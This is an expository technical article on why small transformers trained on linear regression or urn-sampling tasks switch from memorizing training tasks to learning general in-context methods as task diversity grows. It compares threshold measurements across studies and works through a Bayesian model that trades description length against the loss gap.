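# Bayesian and complexity-tradeoff explanations of task-diversity thresholds in trained networks

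## Memorizing and generalizing predictors, and how the threshold between them is measured

A task-diversity threshold is the number of distinct training tasks above which a neural network behaves as if it had learned a general method for a family of tasks. Below the threshold, it behaves as if it had memorized the training tasks. Researchers have found such thresholds by training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on artificial tasks such as linear regression or predicting the next ball drawn from an urn.

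The existence of a threshold is puzzling. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the training loss, which is the average error of its predictions on the training data. For these artificial problems, one can write down the predictor with the lowest possible training loss. It stores a list of the training tasks and uses a rule to recognise which one applies. Networks trained on few tasks end up close to this predictor, but those trained on many tasks learn a general method with a higher training loss. That method works equally well on tasks outside the training data, although the training objective does not reward this.

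A network can apply a learned procedure to unfamiliar problems, where stored answers are of little use. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, connect this difference to AI systems in general. The strategy that prevails determines how a model behaves beyond its training data, and so affects both its capabilities and its risks.

Most explanations of where networks switch from memorizing to generalizing describe a tradeoff between the two solutions. Memorizing fits the training data better, but the general solution has some other advantage, such as needing fewer parameters or being found sooner in training. An alternative explanation is that the network lacks the capacity to store all the tasks. Testing any of these explanations against measured thresholds requires exact definitions of the two solutions and of the threshold.

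### Transformers and in-context learning

A transformer takes in a sequence and predicts what comes next. Each item enters as a vector, a list of numbers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes the two operations that follow. Attention compares each vector with the others and retrieves the relevant ones. A multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network, then transforms what attention retrieved. Together, the two operations make up one layer. The models in this research are tiny by commercial standards, and most have one to eight layers.

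In-context learning is the ability of a network with fixed weights to pick up a rule from the examples in its input. Given several input–output pairs that follow a rule and a new input, the network produces the matching output. Some researchers reserve the term for rules that are new to the network, but *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any use of the context that improves predictions. The broader sense suits the regression and urn experiments because a network that has memorized its training tasks still needs the context to determine which one it has been given.

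### Two families of tasks

In each experiment, the experimenter chooses a family of tasks, each specified by a short list of numbers, then draws D tasks at random from that family and keeps them fixed throughout training. The number D is the task diversity. To make each training sequence, the computer picks one of the D tasks at random and generates data from it. To test for generalization, the experimenter draws new tasks from the same family and measures the network's error on sequences generated from them.

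In linear regression, a task is a weight vector w whose d components come from a standard normal distribution. A sequence contains T pairs (x, y), where each x is a random vector of d numbers and y = w·x plus random noise with variance σ². The network predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The loss is the squared error of these predictions averaged over the sequence, so early predictions count as much as late ones. This matters because the memorizing and generalizing predictors differ most when the context is short.

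In the urn setting, a task is an urn with balls of V colours, described by a list of V probabilities that sum to one. These lists are drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution, so all are equally likely. A sequence is T draws from one urn, with replacement. The network predicts a probability for each colour of the next ball, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Wurgaft and colleagues call this setting "Balls & Urns". Cagnetta and Christensen study a mathematically identical setting, which they call a random topic model, with documents for sequences and words for balls.

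The urn setting is simpler than regression because a predictor needs only the colour counts, not the order of the draws. Regression has the longer experimental record.

### The two predictors

Both solutions are Bayesian predictors that differ only in their prior, which assigns a probability to every possible task before any data arrive. The predictor multiplies each task's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the data in the context under that task. It then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. Its prediction is the average of the individual tasks' predictions, weighted by these posterior probabilities. If tasks occur with the frequencies in the prior, no other predictor has a lower average loss.

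The memorizing predictor's prior puts probability 1/D on each of the D training tasks. The generalizing predictor's prior is the full distribution from which the experimenter drew those tasks. Training sequences come only from the D training tasks, in equal proportions, so the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave the formulas for regression. The memorizing predictor there has the name dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. It estimates the weight vector as a weighted average of the training tasks:

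ŵ = Σᵢ πᵢ wᵢ, where πᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the pairs in the context so far. A task that fits the pairs badly has a large Eᵢ and a weight near zero. Before the first pair, every task has weight 1/D, so the estimate is the average of the task vectors in the list. After a few pairs, one task usually has almost all the weight, and the estimate is nearly equal to that task's vector.

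The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y is the list of their targets and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, this would be ordinary least squares. That term pulls the estimate towards zero, strongly when the context is short and hardly at all when it is long. The formula doesn't use any of the training tasks.

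dMMSE and ridge regression can give very different estimates, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context holds the single pair x = 1, y = 0.5. The squared errors are 0.25 for the first task and 2.25 for the second, so dMMSE gives the first task a weight of 0.98 and estimates w as 0.96. Ridge regression estimates w as 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

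For urns, let nₐ be the number of balls of colour a among the first t draws, and pᵢ(a) the share of that colour in training urn i. The memorizing predictor gives colour a the probability

q(a) = Σᵢ γᵢ pᵢ(a), where γᵢ = Lᵢ / Σⱼ Lⱼ and Lᵢ = Πₐ pᵢ(a)^nₐ

Lᵢ is the likelihood of the draws under urn i: the product, over all colours, of the colour's share raised to the number of times it has come up. The generalizing predictor is much shorter:

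r(a) = (nₐ + 1) / (t + V)

This is the add-one rule, which adds one to the observed count of each colour. Before any draw, it gives every colour probability 1/V, and its predictions approach the observed frequencies as the context grows.

The memorizing predictor stores the D urns, not the individual training sequences, and it performs very well on new sequences from those urns. Cagnetta and Christensen therefore object that the word "memorizing" can mislead, and they prefer "specialised". Most of the literature has kept the older name.

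### Five draws from an urn

Suppose two training urns hold red and blue balls. Urn A is 60% red and urn B is 10% red. Five draws produce four reds and one blue.

Urn A gives these draws a likelihood of 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.05184, and urn B gives them 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.998 for A and 0.002 for B. The memorizing predictor's probability of red on the next draw is therefore 0.998 × 0.6 + 0.002 × 0.1, or about 0.599. The add-one rule, which does not use the urns' compositions, gives (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 0.714.

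Which answer is better depends on where the balls came from. If they came from urn A, the true chance of red is 0.6 and the run of reds was slightly lucky. The memorizing predictor's expected loss on the next draw is then 0.673 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), against 0.703 for the add-one rule. If they came from a new urn with 90% red balls, the memorizing predictor's expected loss is 0.552 nats and the add-one rule's is 0.428. More draws from the new urn do not help the memorizing predictor. After 90 reds in 100 draws it still predicts 0.6, the highest share of red on its list, while the add-one rule predicts 0.892. But every training sequence comes from urn A or urn B, so the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss.

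Trained transformers reproduce both patterns. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer models on urns with 64 colours and sequences of 128 draws. With 32 training urns, the network's loss matched the memorizing predictor's on those urns. On new urns, the network did worse than a uniform guess over all 64 colours because it treated the draws as if they came from one of the 32 training urns. With 8,192 training urns, its loss followed that of the add-one rule on both training and new urns.

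### The 2023 threshold experiment

Raventós and colleagues drew attention to task-diversity thresholds with a regression study. Their tasks had dimension 8, their sequences held 16 examples, and their noise variance was 0.25. The main model had 8 layers and a smaller one had 4. They trained the main model for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, varied the number of training tasks over several orders of magnitude, and compared the network's predictions with those of dMMSE and ridge on both training tasks and new ones.

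With up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks, the network's error closely matched dMMSE's and was as low as possible on training tasks but well above ridge's on new ones. With more tasks, the network's error moved away from dMMSE's and towards ridge's.

Part of this movement is trivial, because dMMSE itself approaches ridge as the number of training tasks grows and they cover the space of possible tasks more densely. Even a network that followed dMMSE exactly would eventually look like a generalizer. But the network approached ridge with far fewer training tasks than dMMSE needed. With about 2¹⁵ training tasks, it matched ridge on new tasks, while dMMSE was still much worse. Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks on a path between two training tasks, where a memorizing predictor has no suitable task on its list. In the middle of the path, the network did as badly as dMMSE with 2⁵ training tasks, beat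 dMMSE but fell short of ridge with 2¹⁰, and matched ridge with 2¹⁵.

The crossover in performance is thus gradual, and these error curves don't identify a particular number of tasks as the threshold. To find one, Raventós and colleagues held D fixed and gave the network more data from the same tasks, raising the batch size from 256 sequences to 512 and then to 1,024. Up to 2¹⁴ tasks, the additional data favoured memorizing, moving the predictions on training tasks towards dMMSE. From 2¹⁵ tasks upwards, it moved the predictions closer to ridge, although more exposure to the same tasks would be expected to favour memorizing however many tasks there were. The threshold for the 8-layer model therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same crossing point. For the 4-layer model, which also has a narrower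 internal representation, the threshold lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks (2,048 and 4,096).

A shortage of data about each task cannot explain these numbers. The baseline run used 128 million sequences, or roughly 3,900 to 7,800 per task near the 8-layer threshold. Each sequence contains 16 noisy measurements of an eight-component vector, so the training data held more than 60,000 measurements of every task, far more than needed to recover the vectors almost exactly. Because dMMSE is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks, Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, a label that Wurgaft and colleagues dispute.

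### Three ways to locate a threshold

The 2023 study defines the threshold by whether more data from the same tasks moves the network towards ridge or away from it. Later studies have mostly measured how close the network is to ridge at a given moment, which gives far lower thresholds.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, examined which predictor a network resembles at the end of training. They kept the dimension at 8 and the number of examples at 16, halved the noise variance to 0.125, and used a 2-layer model wider than those in the earlier study. Each training set contained all the tasks in the smaller sets, which let them compare every network on one shared task. Networks with up to 128 training tasks finished close to dMMSE, and those with 362 or more finished close to ridge. The two networks with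 182 and 256 tasks finished between the two predictors, and their loss was still falling slowly when training stopped. The upper edge of the memorizing range therefore depends partly on the length of training.

Wurgaft and colleagues put a number on the resemblance. Write h for the network, M for the memorizing predictor, G for the generalizing one, and dist for a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ. The relative distance is

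(r + 1) / 2, where r = [dist(h, G) − dist(h, M)] / dist(G, M)

The relative distance is 0 for a network identical to G (r = −1) and 1 for a network identical to M (r = 1). The threshold at a given amount of training is the task count at which the relative distance equals 0.5. In the example with two urns, M predicts 0.599 and G predicts 0.714. If the distance were the plain difference between predictions, a network that predicted 0.65 would have a relative distance of about 0.56, slightly on the memorizing side. For real networks, Wurgaft and colleagues average the distance over many sequences. They use squared differences for regression and, for urns, a symmetrical version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

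The score can mislead when the network's behaviour does not lie on a line between the two predictors. A network that does something else, but is equally far from both, also scores 0.5. This happens early in training, when a regression model may predict the average. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply their theoretical model only once some mixture of M and G approximates the network well.

In one of their regression settings, with dimension 8 and 32 examples per sequence, a network trained on 64 tasks had moved to the memorizing side by 100,000 training steps, while networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks were still on the generalizing side. The 0.5 crossing therefore falls between 64 and 256 tasks.

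| Study | Set-up (dimension 8 throughout) | Criterion | Threshold, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | 8 layers, 16 examples, noise variance 0.25, 128 million sequences at baseline | More data moves the network towards ridge | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Raventós and colleagues | 4 layers, otherwise the same problem | More data moves the network towards ridge | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2 wide layers, 16 examples, noise variance 0.125, 154 million sequences | Resemblance at the end of training | Memorizing up to 128, ridge from 362 |
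| Wurgaft and colleagues | Narrow model, 32 examples, noise variance 0.03, 13 million sequences | Relative distance of 0.5 after 100,000 steps | Between 64 and 256 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of at least 64 on nearly the same regression problem. Some of that gap must come from the set-ups, because the models differ in depth and width, which can both affect the threshold, and the noise levels also differ. Carroll and colleagues caution that some of their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

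The criteria also disagree within a single set of runs, where differences in set-up cannot be the reason. The 8-layer network of Raventós and colleagues resembled dMMSE only up to about 64 tasks. With several thousand tasks, it already outperformed dMMSE by a wide margin on new problems, yet training on more data still moved it back towards dMMSE. Such a network is well on the way to generalizing if judged by its current predictions, but below the threshold if judged by how those predictions change with more data.

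The choice of measure can even determine whether a network appears to move toward generalizing or memorizing during training. With 256 or 512 regression tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the network's distance to ridge shrank during training, which puts it above the threshold by the 2023 criterion. But its distance to the memorizing predictor shrank faster, so the relative distance rose. Researchers separately dispute whether such a network would eventually cross over if training continued.

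A theory that predicts "the threshold" must specify which of these quantities it predicts, and for what amount of training and model size. A formula that gave 200 tasks for dimension 8 would agree well with the measurements of Carroll and colleagues but miss the 8-layer figure of Raventós and colleagues by a factor of eighty or more. Without a stated criterion, the same formula could be counted as a success or a failure.

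### Transience

The amount of training matters because a network can behave like the generalizing predictor at first and like the memorizing one after more training, a pattern called transience. Wurgaft and colleagues date the change to when the relative distance crosses 0.5.

Aaditya Singh and colleagues made the phenomenon widely known in 2023 with a study of transformers that learn to classify items from examples in the context. Madhur Panwar and colleagues then observed it in linear regression. Carroll and colleagues, who credit both groups, named the regression version "transient ridge". With 128 training tasks, their network came closest to ridge's performance on new tasks at about step 14,700. Its performance on new tasks then worsened, and by the end of training at step 150,000 it was close to dMMSE. Networks with very few tasks approached dMMSE more or less directly, while those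 with 362 or more approached ridge and stayed there. Raventós and colleagues had recorded a similar reversal in their 4-layer model, whose distance to ridge first fell and then rose when the number of tasks was below the threshold.

The same happens with urns. Cagnetta and Christensen trained a one-layer transformer on 512 urns with 32 colours and varied the number of training sequences. At first, adding sequences lowered the loss on both training urns and new urns towards that of the add-one rule. Past a certain point, the loss on training urns kept falling to that of the memorizing predictor, while the loss on new urns rose. The "amount of training" here is the size of the data set, but in the regression studies it is usually the number of steps, so comparisons have to account for this difference.

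Because of transience, the threshold number of tasks depends on how long the network is trained. A figure such as "between 64 and 256 tasks after 100,000 steps" therefore applies only to that amount of training. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, the network trained on 128 tasks would have counted as close to ridge if they had stopped at step 15,000, but as memorizing if they had stopped at step 150,000.

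Gibson and colleagues found that two separate thresholds can exist. They trained 2-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains, random sequences in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. All the networks first learned a crude general rule that predicts each state from its overall frequency in the sequence. When the number of training chains was below the lower threshold, the networks then memorized and never learned the best general method, which predicts from the observed frequencies of transitions between neighbouring states. Between the two thresholds, they learned this method but later switched to memorizing. Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that above the higher threshold a network keeps the general method indefinitely. They attribute the lower threshold to a race between circuits inside the network and the higher one to a limit on what the network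 can represent, so an explanation that is correct for one threshold may be wrong for the other.

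## What memorizing gains in fit, and how the gain shrinks as tasks are added

On sequences from the training tasks, the memorizing predictor has a lower average loss than the generalizing one. The difference is the loss gap, which Wurgaft and colleagues write as ΔL(D). Several explanations of the threshold use this gap and differ mainly in what they weigh it against. For urns and regression, the gap depends only on the tasks and the two predictors' formulas, so one can calculate it without training a network.

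The loss gap also measures how much the two predictors differ. In regression, dMMSE predicts the mean of the possible targets given the context, and any other prediction increases the expected loss by its squared distance from that mean. The gap therefore equals the mean squared difference between the ridge and dMMSE predictions on training sequences. Cagnetta and Christensen derive the equivalent result for urns, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the squared difference. In both cases, the gap is zero only if the predictors agree on every context the training tasks can produce.

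### Identifying one of D known tasks

Even a predictor given the urn's exact composition cannot predict the draws with certainty, so some loss is unavoidable. The penalty for not knowing the urn is the total extra loss over the sequence.

For the memorizing predictor, this cost has a simple ceiling. The probabilities of successive draws multiply, so a predictor's losses over a sequence add up to the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole sequence. For the memorizing predictor, that probability is the average of the D urns' likelihoods. If z is the urn in use, the average is at least L_z/D, because the other urns' likelihoods cannot be negative. Taking logarithms gives

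−ln[(1/D) Σᵢ Lᵢ] ≤ −ln L_z + ln D

The extra loss is therefore at most ln D nats for a sequence of any length, which is 4.16 nats for 64 urns and 6.93 nats for 1,024.

In the earlier two-urn example, five draws from urn A, which is 60% red, produced four reds and one blue. The memorizing predictor's total loss on those draws is 3.651 nats, compared with 2.960 for a predictor given urn A's composition. The difference of 0.691 is just under the ceiling of ln 2, about 0.693.

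Almost all of this extra loss occurs early in the sequence. Cagnetta and Christensen show that the posterior odds on each wrong urn shrink exponentially as draws accumulate, so the context needed to identify the right urn grows only like ln D. Draws after that point add almost nothing to the memorizing predictor's extra loss.

### Estimating a task from scratch

The generalizing predictor has no list to choose from, and its estimate of the urn's composition keeps improving but never becomes exact. Once the number of draws t is much larger than the number of colours V, its average extra loss on the next draw is about (V − 1)/(2t). The V − 1 is the number of free parameters in an urn, since the V probabilities must sum to one. Summing 1/t over T draws gives roughly ln T, so the total extra loss grows like (V − 1)/2 × ln T.

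The same law holds for many models besides urns. Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, explain that a Bayesian predictor's total extra loss, averaged over its prior, equals the mutual information between the unknown parameters and the observations, which is the amount of information the observations contain about the parameters. The generalizing predictor's average total extra loss is therefore exactly the amount of information a context contains about its task. For smooth families with p parameters, this grows like (p/2) ln T, a result that Haussler and Opper trace to early work by Ibragimov and Hasminskii.

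In the two-urn example, the add-one rule's excess loss over the first five draws is 0.44 nats, less than the memorizing predictor's 0.69. If urn A has produced 60 reds after 100 draws, the add-one rule's excess loss has risen to 2.10 nats, while the memorizing predictor's is still 0.69.

For long enough contexts, the gap per sequence is therefore about

(p/2) ln T + c − ln D

where c is a constant that depends on the family of tasks. Longer contexts widen the gap and additional tasks narrow it. The formula stops working when ln D approaches the generalizing predictor's cost. By then the training tasks lie so close together that a context of length T cannot distinguish neighbouring ones, and a list of tasks is worth little more than the full distribution.

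### Eight colours and 128 draws

Wurgaft and colleagues ran one of their main urn experiments with eight colours and sequences of 128 draws. An urn then has seven free parameters. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, analysed the constant c as well as the logarithmic term. For a flat prior over eight-colour urns, the resulting formula is

(7/2) ln(128/2πe) + 4(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7) − ln 7! ≈ 7.05 + 10.37 − 8.53 ≈ 8.9 nats

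This is a large-sample approximation, and 128 draws are slightly too few for it. The flat prior includes many urns in which some colour is very rare, and the approximation is poor for those urns. Cagnetta and Christensen give the add-one rule's exact average loss at each position, and summing the extra loss over all 128 positions gives 9.23 nats.

Subtracting ln D and dividing by 128 gives a lower limit on the gap per draw, because not knowing which of the D urns is in use adds at most ln D to the memorizing predictor's total loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Applying this to the ratio of the two predictors' probabilities for a whole sequence gives an upper limit of ln(1 + A/D) on the total gap, where A is about 64,000 for these urns.

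| Training urns | ln D | Gap per draw, at least (8.9 nats) | Gap per draw, at least (exact 9.23 nats) | Gap per draw, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| 256 | 5.55 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| 4,096 | 8.32 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| 16,384 | 9.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

These values are averages over randomly sampled sets of training urns. The add-one rule can do somewhat better or worse on a particular set, but with 64 urns the typical deviation is only about 0.001 nats per draw.

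With few urns, 128 draws almost always identify the right one, so the true gap should be close to the exact lower limit. That limit reaches zero at about 10,200 urns, but the gap is still positive there and continues to shrink as urns are added. When D is well above 64,000, the upper limit falls in proportion to 1/D. At 100,000 urns, the gap is at most 0.004 nats per draw.

The add-one rule's average loss is about 1.79 nats per draw, so with 1,024 urns perfect memorization would lower the loss by only 1% to 2%.

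### Where in the context the gap arises

With 64 urns, most of the gap comes from later draws. The first 16 contribute at most about 1 nat of a total of at least 5.1 nats. Early on, both predictors are uncertain about the urn. The memorizing predictor later identifies it, while the add-one rule still makes a small error on every draw.

In regression, the gap arises much earlier in the sequence. Carroll and colleagues compared the losses at each position in sequences of 16 examples and found that dMMSE and ridge differ most on the first five. They also used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of predictions varies. One direction tracked the difference between dMMSE and ridge, and the predictions for the third, fourth and fifth examples contributed most to it.

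Those positions matter because dMMSE needs fewer examples than ridge, as a rough calculation shows. Before any example, both estimates of the weight vector are at or near zero if there are many tasks, so both predictors have an expected squared error of about 8, excluding noise. Each example then constrains the ridge estimate in one more of the weight vector's eight dimensions, so its error after m examples is roughly 8 − m. dMMSE only has to identify one task from its list. With a noise variance of 0.125, an example can supply up to about 2.1 nats of information, and picking one of 128 tasks takes 4.85 nats, so three or four examples may be enough. When predicting the fifth example, ridge may still have an error of about 4, while dMMSE has almost none. After more than eight examples, the ridge estimate is constrained in every dimension and ridge nearly catches up.

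The choice of loss strengthens this pattern. Squared error grows much faster with the size of a mistake than the logarithmic loss used for urns does, so large early mistakes count more under squared error.

Carroll and colleagues also evaluated both formulas directly on the training distributions and found that the gap between their average losses shrinks as tasks are added.

### Why the gap alone cannot produce a threshold

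Carroll and colleagues point out that specializing in the training tasks can lower the expected training loss at every finite D, so memorizing can still offer an advantage when a network switches to the general method. Given enough data and capacity, a learner that optimized only for fit would memorize the training tasks, however many there were.

Memorizing still has a considerable advantage at the point where networks stop doing it. In the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues, the 8-layer network's threshold lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. To compare the predictors in nats, suppose that each gives a full probability distribution for y instead of a single number. Ridge's excess log loss per sequence, relative to a predictor that knows the task, is then the average of ½ ln det(I + XᵀX/σ²). This is about 15.4 nats for eight dimensions, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25.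 The memorizing predictor's excess loss with 32,768 tasks is at most 10.4 nats. The difference of at least 5 nats means that the memorizing predictor typically gives a sequence roughly 150 times the probability that ridge does, and the baseline training run contained 128 million sequences.

This fits the earlier finding that networks just above the threshold matched ridge on new tasks, while dMMSE still did much worse on them. Raventós and colleagues note that solutions with lower training loss exist in this range, but the networks did not learn them.

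The effect of dimension is further evidence against a vanishing gap as the cause of the threshold. Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment in 16 and 32 dimensions, lengthening the context in proportion and keeping the signal-to-noise ratio fixed, so ridge's excess loss in nats is proportional to the dimension. In 8 dimensions, ln D equals that loss at about 5 million tasks. This number roughly squares with each doubling of the dimension, exceeding 10 trillion in 16 dimensions. The measured threshold only about doubled each time, from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶ tasks. With 2²⁰ (about a million) tasks, dMMSE differed more from ridge as the dimension rose, yet the trained networks stayed close to ridge in all three cases.

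A shrinking gap in fit can slow the switch to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the switching time could approach infinity once the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. But even a small advantage in fit favors memorizing, so it delays the switch only if memorizing also carries a penalty. The tradeoff accounts disagree about whether that penalty comes from the length of the memorizing predictor's description, the shape of the loss surface around it, or the number of parameters that the training data must determine.

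## A hierarchical Bayesian model that prices predictors by compressed length

A list of tasks gets longer with each added task, but the add-one rule and ridge regression stay the same length however many tasks a network trains on. Wurgaft and colleagues use this difference as the penalty on memorizing. Their model weighs each predictor's description length against the loss gap, which gives a formula for how closely a network should resemble the memorizing predictor, given the number of tasks and the amount of training.

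The reasoning follows rational analysis, a method that the psychologist John R. Anderson introduced into cognitive science. The researcher works out what behaviour would be optimal given a learner's surroundings, goal and limitations, and checks whether the learner behaves that way. For a neural network, the surroundings are the training data, the goal is a low training loss, and the limitations are the biases of the architecture and the training procedure. Researchers can use the method without access to the weights, but it does not identify which mechanisms inside the network produce the behaviour.

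### Belief at two levels

Within a single context, both predictors already update the probabilities of possible tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues make the model hierarchical by adding a higher level, which assigns probabilities to the two predictors themselves. Training changes the probabilities of the predictors, while the context changes the probabilities of the tasks.

A Bayesian who is unsure which of two predictors is right averages their predictions. If M is the memorizing predictor and G the generalizing one, the network's prediction should therefore be

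p·M + (1 − p)·G, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

Let p be the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor M after training, and let η be the logarithm of the posterior odds, p/(1 − p). In the earlier two-urn example, M gave red a probability of 0.599 and G gave it 0.714. At η = 0, the two predictors have equal weight and the average is about 0.656. At η = 2, M has 88% of the weight and the average is 0.613.

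In this model, η depends only on the number of tasks and the amount of training, so the weights on the predictors stay the same while the network reads a context. A fully Bayesian learner would treat the context as further evidence about which predictor to use. In the earlier example, a new urn produced 90 reds in 100 draws, and the most similar urn on the list was 60% red. Those draws are about a billion times more probable under the add-one rule than under the memorizing predictor, so a fully Bayesian learner would usually switch from its list to the add-one rule.

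Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this complication by applying the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, and they name new tasks as an important next step. This restriction is substantial because the threshold matters mainly for what a network does with new tasks. Fixed weights may still describe some networks fairly well, such as the one that Cagnetta and Christensen trained on 32 urns, which kept using its list when the draws came from new urns.

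### Deriving the posterior odds

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a predictor Q is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the training data. In logarithms,

ln P(Q | data) = ln P(data | Q) + ln P(Q) + constant

The constant is the same for both predictors and cancels when one compares them.

An ideal learner would count every prediction in the training data as evidence. The log-probability of the data under Q would then be minus the number of predictions times Q's average loss, L_Q. Neural networks learn more slowly than this, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace the actual number with a smaller effective number:

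ln P(data | Q) ≈ −N_eff · L_Q

Their first assumption supplies N_eff. In many settings, a network's loss falls towards its final value as a power law, with an excess of A/n^α after n steps. They add up this excess over N training steps and divide by the loss that an ideal Bayesian learner would remove in one update, which they take to be L_Q. For α between 0 and 1, the sum of 1/n^α is close to N^(1−α)/(1 − α), so

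N_eff ≈ [A / ((1 − α)·L_Q)] · N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

The constant γ absorbs everything that does not depend on N. If α is 0.5, four times as much training gives only twice as much evidence.

This derivation works only if both predictors share one value of N_eff. L_Q differs between them, and if each predictor's own L_Q set its N_eff, the product N_eff · L_Q would be the same for both. The evidence would then cancel, leaving no reason ever to prefer memorizing. Sharing one value is a natural choice, since the speed of learning should be a property of the network and not of the predictor under comparison. But because the derivation needs this extra assumption, the power law motivates the factor N^(1−α) without strictly implying it.

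The second assumption is a bias towards simple solutions, and it supplies the prior. The Kolmogorov complexity of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Algorithmic information theory assigns a predictor of length C a prior probability proportional to 2^(−C), so each additional bit halves the probability. A program's length may be a poor guide to how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement, and Wurgaft and colleagues allow for this by raising C to a power β:

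P(Q) ∝ 2^(−C^β), and therefore ln P(Q) = −ln 2 · C^β + constant

Putting the two assumptions together gives the log posterior of each predictor:

ln P(M | data) = −γN^(1−α) L_M − ln 2 · C_M^β + constant

ln P(G | data) = −γN^(1−α) L_G − ln 2 · C_G^β + constant

Subtracting G's line from M's gives the log posterior odds:

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β)

The evidence term, which contains the loss gap ΔL, favours memorizing and grows throughout training. The complexity term normally favours the general method and stays constant for a given set of tasks. Early in training the complexity term is larger, so the network generalizes. With enough training the evidence term outweighs it and the network switches to memorizing, which explains why generalization is transient. Adding tasks delays the switch because it narrows the loss gap and lengthens the list of tasks to memorize.

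The formula does not apply to the earliest part of training, when the prior alone would lead it to predict that an untrained network generalizes extremely well. To choose a starting point in each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how badly the best mixture of M and G fitted the network throughout training. They applied the formula only once this misfit had fallen to 20% of the way from its lowest value to its highest, or 10% for regression. They chose these percentages by judgement, so the model does not predict when it starts to apply.

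### What the three constants do

In the urn experiments, each training step used 64 sequences, typically of 128 draws, for a total of 8,192 predictions. An ideal learner that used all of this evidence and followed the standard simplicity prior would have α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 8,192.

Such a learner would memorize far more readily than real networks do. If each urn takes 256 bits to store, enough for eight colours at 32 bits each, then the penalty for a list of 4,096 urns is about 727,000 nats. Even with the lowest estimate of the loss gap, the ideal learner's gain in fit would exceed that penalty in fewer than 20,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues trained their main networks for 100,000 steps on at most 4,096 tasks, so an ideal learner would memorize across the whole urn experiment, but the networks trained on many urns generalized instead. On this account, the observed thresholds depend on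 how inefficiently networks use evidence compared with how strongly they avoid complexity, and the fitted constants express that balance.

The exponent β has an especially large effect. If each predictor needs 4,000 bits of program code and the memorizing one also stores 64 urns, the prior odds against memorizing are 2^16,384 to 1 with β = 1, about 10²⁴ to 1 with β = 0.5, and only about 4 to 1 with β = 0.2. The exponent α controls how quickly further training loses its value as evidence, and γ sets the overall amount of evidence per unit of loss.

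### The switching time and the threshold

The predictors have equal weight when η = 0, which should correspond to a relative distance of 0.5. Solving for the amount of training gives the switching time:

N* = [ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β) / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

The following example uses round numbers chosen for illustration, not fitted to any network. Let α and β both be 0.5 and let γ be 10. Each predictor needs 4,000 bits of code, and each stored urn adds 256 bits. The urns have eight colours and the sequences have 128 draws, so the lower estimates of the loss gap from the previous section apply.

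For 64 urns, the memorizing predictor takes 4,000 + 64 × 256 = 20,384 bits. The square roots of 20,384 and 4,000 differ by 79.5, so the complexity term is 0.693 × 79.5, or about 55 nats. Dividing by γΔL = 0.37 gives 149, and squaring that gives a switching time of about 22,000 steps.

| Training urns | Memorizing predictor, bits | Complexity term, nats | Loss gap, nats per draw | Switching time, steps |
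|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20,384 | 55 | 0.037 | 22,000 |
| 256 | 69,536 | 139 | 0.026 | 280,000 |
| 1,024 | 266,144 | 314 | 0.015 | 4 million |

A run of 100,000 steps is long enough for the network to switch with 64 urns but not with 256, so the threshold lies between them. More precisely, the threshold is the number of tasks at which the evidence term equals the complexity term, with N held fixed. Adding tasks lowers the evidence term and raises the complexity term, so they can cross only once, here at about 145 urns. Using the upper limit on the loss gap instead would give about 250.

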